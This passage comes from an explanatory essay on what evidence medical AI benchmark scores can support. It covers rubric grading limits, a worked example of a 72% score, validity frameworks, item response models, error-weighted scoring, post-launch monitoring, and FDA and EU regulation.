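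But the gains flattened out, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that adding more criteria would never have raised the story model's accuracy above about 0.668. Across all the tasks, better wording added at most 0.05, and an ideal grader at most 0.031. The gap may be smaller than the 57% implies, because the full model's accuracy on the stories fell towards 0.73 when they removed clues unrelated to quality. Measured against that figure, the criteria capture about 72%.

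It is also uncertain whether the remainder is expertise. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out some other explanations but have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. Votes for a story reflect taste and fashion as well as skill, and the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement. Editors' lists of the best stories showed no gap. A panel of physicians is more like those editors than like a crowd of voters, so a good medical rubric may capture more than the story figures suggest.

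The example closest to medicine comes from earlier research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Extra rules didn't fix this, but inspectors disagreed less when they reviewed one another's work. That is a good reason to have physicians discuss hard cases before adding more items to the rubric.

The argument from tacit knowledge is weaker for diagnosis than for judgments that no test can settle. Blood tests can confirm a cardiologist's hunch even if she can't explain it, and an evaluator can compare an AI's diagnosis with those tests without putting the hunch into words. But no test will settle whether a reply would persuade a frightened man to call an ambulance without making him panic, so the argument has more force there.

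### Which remedies suit medicine?

Blind comparison of whole answers would suit discharge letters, explanations and replies to patients, because readers can judge most of their strengths from the text. It would also separate the two chest-pain replies that tied at 50%, since almost any doctor would choose the one that urges emergency care. But it shows only which answer is better, and both could be unsafe. It also works poorly for diagnosis. Two experts can prefer the more thorough account of indigestion when the patient is having a heart attack, and an hour of careful reading won't correct them if the case omits the decisive fact.

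Acceptance by the real recipient is harder to apply to medicine, because it isn't obvious who the recipient is. Patients receive the advice, but they usually can't tell whether it is right. A doctor who has to sign a prescription or act on a referral is closer to a maintainer, and doctors already decide every day whether to sign something unchanged. But doctors can reject good work, at least in part, as clinicians in the Kenyan trial often did. They can also accept bad work and never find out. Faulty patches tend to be reported as bugs, but a patient with a missed diagnosis may go to another hospital.

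Medical evaluators could adopt METR's baseline of human work with little extra work. They would mix plans that clinicians had used, and that had turned out well, with the AI's plans and ask reviewers to judge them without labels. If reviewers rejected a third of the clinicians' plans, that rate would be a baseline for interpreting a 60% rejection rate for the AI. The *Science* study's management comparison would have been more convincing if the answers its graders marked had included newly collected ones from physicians.

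Attacking the grader costs even less and puts no patient at risk. A benchmark's builders could follow ETS's example by inviting clinicians to write the most dangerous reply that still earns a high score. Farrow and colleagues did something similar by inserting errors. Such attacks are worth repeating whenever the grader changes. They can expose a bad score, but if they fail, that is evidence only that the grader is hard to fool.

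A second human reader works for examinations because candidates can wait for their results. Benchmarks could also use one, with physicians rereading answers when graders disagree about a critical item. But this can't protect someone asking a chatbot about chest pain at night, because no second reader is available then.

PaperBench's most useful safeguard, running the code and checking the results, has no quick equivalent in medicine. A computer can run a program in minutes and rerun it after every change. A treatment takes days or years to show its effect, the same patient can't start over with a different treatment, and serious failures are rare. Even the Kenyan trial, with thousands of patients, was too small to detect a modest benefit. For diagnosis, evaluators can come closer to this kind of check by using old cases in which a scan, a biopsy or a later admission has already revealed the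 answer. Treatment is harder to check because the records only show what happened under the doctors' plan, so evaluators can't see what would have happened under the AI's.

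## What evidence is needed before a score supports a claim of clinical competence?

*Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, points out that nobody can check most treatment answers directly, so readers have to rely on the method that produced them. That method needs its own evidence, and how much depends on what someone wants to claim from the score.

### What benchmark papers usually offer

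*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the Oxford chatbot study, reviewed how the builders of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. The review began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

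| What the paper does | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The 16.0% figure is more worrying for anyone comparing models, because without a margin of error a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

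These figures are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. The figures are also only indirect evidence about medical rubrics, because just 17.1% of the benchmarks used a language model as a grader and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues base eight recommendations and a checklist on their findings, and several apply directly to rubrics. Benchmark builders should define the ability they want to test and score its parts separately. They should check any automated step in the marking for bias, which for a rubric means the AI grader. They should choose cases according to a plan, keep some unpublished, and report the spread of raters' opinions where the marks are subjective.

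The recommendation to analyse errors may be the most useful. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, replies lost points because the rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. An evaluator who looked only at the total scores would have blamed the models for those lost points.

However, no item on the checklist requires builders to compare scores with results outside the test. Bean and colleagues ask them to justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications, but they can do this by argument alone. A medical benchmark could therefore satisfy the whole checklist even if nobody knew how its scores related to patient care.

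### Matching the claim to the evidence

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts Kane's framework to machine learning. In this approach, every inference from a score depends on conditions that new evidence can support or undermine. A modest claim depends on weaker conditions, so it needs less evidence. The table applies this idea to increasingly strong medical claims.

| Claim | Inference it adds | Study that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
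|---|---|---|---|
| Meets these experts' items on these cases | Scoring | Physicians re-mark a sample of replies | The grader gives points that physicians withhold |
| Would score as well on similar cases | Generalisation | New, unpublished cases and repeated runs | The score falls sharply on the new cases |
| Reasons well on unseen cases | From the answer to the ability behind it | Researchers change a decisive fact in each case | The diagnosis stays the same when it should change |
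| Diagnoses real patients accurately | Extrapolation to patients | Consecutive patients with confirmed diagnoses | Accuracy is much lower than on written cases |
| Helps clinicians decide | Extrapolation to people who use it | A randomised comparison with and without the AI | Clinicians ignore good advice or follow bad advice |
| Is safe to use in this clinic | Decision | A monitored trial in that clinic against usual care | More patients come to harm than under usual care |

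A claim doesn't always need every row above it. A tool that reminds doctors about drug interactions could help them make decisions without reasoning well itself. But it would still need evidence from the clinicians who use it, because no result higher in the table shows how they will respond to a reminder.

### A score of 72%

Suppose a company tests a model on 400 written conversations, using a rubric written by physicians. The model scores 72%, and the company announces that the model is ready to advise patients.

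The scoring inference comes first. Independent physicians re-mark a sample and find that the AI grader accepts 95% of the items they consider met, but also 30% of those they consider unmet. If a share *p* of the items is really met, and all items carry equal positive points, then

$$0.95p + 0.30(1-p) = 0.72 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.42}{0.65} \approx 0.65$$

By the physicians' standard, the model's score is therefore about 65%.

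The overall score may also hide the most important failures. Suppose 40 of the 400 conversations describe an emergency, and the model doesn't advise getting emergency care in 8 of them. If that advice is worth 10 of the 40 points available in each conversation, each omission lowers that conversation's score by 25 percentage points. Together, the 8 omissions lower the benchmark score by 8 × 25 / 400 = 0.5 percentage points, from 72.5% to 72%.

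The next step is generalisation. If conversation scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average is 25/√400 = 1.25 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69.5% to 74.5%. The model's success rate in emergencies is much less certain than this average, because 32 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 65% and 90%. The company would need several hundred emergency conversations to narrow that range to a few points on either side.

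The company has no evidence for extrapolation. Every conversation in its test was written in advance, and the Oxford study showed how much can go wrong when people describe their own symptoms. The company could ask people with real complaints to use the model, then compare their decisions with a clinician's assessment. If many of them left out the aching arm, or read the advice and stayed at home, the claim would fail at this step.

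Even with a good result, the decision depends on what users would do without the model and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 users have an emergency, the model advises 80% of them to go to hospital, and everyone follows the advice they get. Then 160 of them go, which is 20 fewer than if they had phoned a nurse who catches 90% of emergencies, but 20 more than if they had relied on their own judgement and 70% had gone. If the model also sent 10% of the other 9,800 users to hospital, 980 people would go needlessly, about six for every real emergency it caught.

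Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for weak evidence at another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's comparison of such an argument to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Even when no step is obviously weak, small doubts about each one add up. If each of the four inferences has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of holding (0.8⁴).

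The same paper describes another problem, especially common in AI, which arises when different groups produce the evidence in separate studies and someone combines it later. The company might cite one study in which physicians agreed with an AI grader and another in which a chatbot helped doctors. If the first study used a different grader from the company's and the second used a different model, the two studies don't form a connected argument about the company's model. The second study also tested whether a chatbot helped doctors, whereas the company wants to advise patients.

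The test does support a narrower statement. The company could say that its model earned 72% of the points in 400 written conversations, name the grader and its error rates, and disclose that the model left out emergency advice in 8 of 40 emergencies. A hospital could use that information to decide whether to test the model further.

### Testing the benchmark against a hospital's own records

A hospital can test for itself whether a benchmark predicts how well models perform on its patients' cases. It could repeat the experiment in which Alaa and colleagues matched exam questions to hospital notes or, more simply, run several models on its past cases and check whether they rank in the same order as on the benchmark.

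McKinney and colleagues describe two precautions such a study needs. The first is to include patients consecutively, which keeps unclear cases in the sample, because a doctor who picks the cases will probably prefer textbook ones. The second is to show the model only what was known at the time. If the task is to recognise sepsis, a record showing that a doctor has already started antibiotics reveals the answer.

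Private records are also unlikely to have leaked into a model's training data. But one hospital rarely has enough confirmed cases to tell similar models apart. With 200 patients, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. A hospital could still use a sample of that size to rule out a poor model.

### Estimating the ability behind the score

Another approach uses statistics to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it happened to get. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 language models on multiple-choice questions from 11 medical topics. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

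$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it answers a sharp question (*a* = 2) correctly 88% of the time and a blunt one (*a* = 0.5) only 62% of the time. A right answer to a hard, sharp question therefore raises the estimate of ability more than a right answer to an easy one.

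First they checked whether the questions in each topic measured a single ability, and removed those that didn't fit. This left 645 of the 1,100 questions. Only 31 of the 100 questions on communication skills remained, which suggests that "communication" covers several abilities that one score can't represent well. HealthBench also reports communication quality as a single axis, so the same check would be worth doing there.

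The method correctly predicted 83.3% of the answers that new models gave to questions held back from the analysis. Luo and colleagues also report that its rankings matched outside benchmarks better than plain accuracy did in four of six comparisons, and equally well in the other two. The improvements were small. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, with 12 models in common, the method put only one more pair of models in the same order as the benchmark. On HealthBench, where only eight models could be compared, the two methods tied, with each matching the benchmark's order for roughly three quarters of the pairs.

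The title overstates what the study shows, because every question required only a single-letter answer. The method could still help rubric writers find items that don't help measure overall ability, but they would have to be careful about which ones they removed. For example, if almost every model urges emergency care for chest pain, that item would barely separate strong models from weak ones, but it should stay in the rubric because a model that fails it is dangerous.

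Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so a factor that explains many scores at once may mostly reflect size rather than ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in existing methods and proposed a statistical model in which size influences ability and ability influences scores. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that ignores measurement error. The data came from a general leaderboard, so nobody yet knows whether the improvement carries over to medicine.

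### Choosing a test to suit the ability

Sun and colleagues suggest deciding which ability to measure before choosing the form of test. An exam can't measure empathy, for instance, so they suggest having a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. A joke that might cheer up someone in a mildly bad mood would be a serious failure in that conversation.

They hope such tests will eventually predict how a system will do on each case. A hospital could then accept the system's answer where success is very likely, reject it where failure is likely, and have a doctor review the rest. That would save doctors a great deal of time, but the predictions would have to be far more accurate than they are now. Even on multiple-choice questions, Luo and colleagues got about one prediction in six wrong.

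### Separate scores for completeness, correctness and safety

A rubric's total score usually combines several qualities. Jiang and colleagues propose scoring completeness (how much of what was needed the answer contains) separately from correctness (how much of what it contains is right), and capping the score when an answer misses something critical for safety. They cite a study of long expert-level texts in nine fields. Models in that study covered more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model's overall accuracy score was 33.4 out of 100, and coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

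A small example shows what a single number can hide. Suppose that a patient needs ten things in a treatment plan.

| | Long plan | Short plan |
|---|---|---|
| Needed steps included | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Unsuitable steps included | 12 | 0 |
| Score if both errors count equally | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Score if omissions count nine times as much | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The scores come from the Tversky index, which McKinney and colleagues recommend when one kind of error is more costly than the other:

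$$T = \frac{\text{included}}{\text{included} + \alpha \times \text{unsuitable} + \beta \times \text{omitted}}$$

The first version sets α and β to 0.5, and the second sets α to 0.1 and β to 0.9. Neither choice is wrong, because the right weights depend on who will use the plan. Omissions probably matter more when a doctor will check the plan and cross out what isn't needed, while unsuitable steps matter more when a patient might follow all of them. If evaluators publish the counts, each reader can choose weights that suit their setting.

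For AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves, *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) also recommends assessing the safety of the process and the resources it uses. An agent that ordered 30 tests to reach the right diagnosis would then score lower than one that ordered three.

Jiang and colleagues present their scheme as a design not yet validated. Separate scores make it easier to see what went wrong, but any flaw in the underlying items can carry over into those scores.

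### When the model changes before the study ends

Developers can reasonably object that such validation is too slow. By the time a clinical trial reports results, they may have replaced the model several times. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) makes this argument, describing a pre-launch study as a snapshot of one model version and one group of patients. Innolitics helps companies bring AI devices to market, so it has a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but the description is accurate.

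The objection is strongest against requiring a large trial for every new version. Much of the other evidence in the table is quicker to collect. Once a hospital has assembled a set of confirmed cases, it can test a new model on them in days. It can then run the model alongside ordinary care, with nobody acting on its output, before considering a randomised comparison. McKinney and colleagues describe a hierarchy of evidence in this order.

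Some findings also stay relevant after a model is outdated. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which is now old, and found that clinicians often didn't act on good advice. That finding concerns people and their working conditions, so a better model won't necessarily change it.

A clinic can also keep using the version that researchers tested. The evidence then applies directly, but the clinic misses later improvements. If a company can foresee a change, it can already submit a plan for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve in advance, as Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* explains.

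Innolitics favours less testing before launch and more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal problems that no test anticipated, but it is poor at finding rare ones quickly. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and clinicians review a random 200 each month. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one such conversation is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Clinicians would need to review about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. Monitoring also finds these failures only after people have received the advice. It is therefore a good substitute for repeated trials of a low-risk tool, but a weak one for testing whether a chatbot recognises emergencies.

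### How researchers limit their claims

Some benchmark papers now state what their scores can't support. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which tests medical AI in simulated consultations, warns that its results are not evidence of clinical effectiveness, benefit to patients or safe use without supervision. It also discloses that one organisation supplied the cases, the scoring system, the AI under test and the physicians' review, and that the reviewers were not blinded. These disclosures are more useful than the general warning because they show where the scores are most likely to be too high.

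Many journals now require authors to follow a reporting checklist. According to McKinney and colleagues, TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models across medicine and emphasises results for each task, while FLAIR covers radiology. MI-CLEAR-LLM sets minimum requirements for reports of accuracy. A company that followed TRIPOD-LLM would have to report more than an overall score of 72%. But a checklist can only make a weak study easier to recognise, and a company's press release doesn't have to follow one.

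### What regulators require

Regulators have more influence over what a company can claim. In the United States, the rules for a medical device depend heavily on its intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most of the roughly 1,450 authorised AI devices reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance.

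The FDA also considers whether software that advises professionals supports their judgement or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The same model could therefore face different requirements as a reference tool for doctors than as an adviser to patients.

The FDA has little precedent for authorising AI that generates free text. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised such a device. However, Innolitics reports that it cleared UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the care, in December 2025. The discrepancy may depend on whether such a narrow use counts as generative AI.

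In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a possible new approach in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses changes no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the main idea, which borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge and safety. Because these may miss problems with users, workflow or particular groups of patients, its maker would then confirm the results with other evidence, such as past patient records, silent deployment, consultations with actors or a prospective study. The FDA would evaluate the finished product that users see, and riskier products would need stronger evidence.

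Under this approach, the invented company's 72% would cover only part of the first stage. Its product would also count as fairly risky. Innolitics reports that the FDA gives advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as an example of a high-risk function, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. The agency would also count sending everyone to hospital as a failure, which many rubrics don't. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stricter controls than those for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

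The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She also notes that the paper doesn't explain how makers should define the requirements that would determine pass marks. Without those requirements, a benchmark can rank devices but can't show that any of them is good enough.

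Commenters disagree about who should carry the burden. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for a device's safety and performance. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports weighing a device's independence against the harm a wrong answer could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

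The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the maker's intended purpose and counts promotional statements as evidence of it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside body's assessment, and it falls into the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Its maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for AI in such devices, though these don't apply before August 2027. A company that advertised its model in Europe as "ready to advise patients" about chest pain would therefore probably be declaring a medical purpose, and would need clinical evidence for it whatever the model scored on a rubric.
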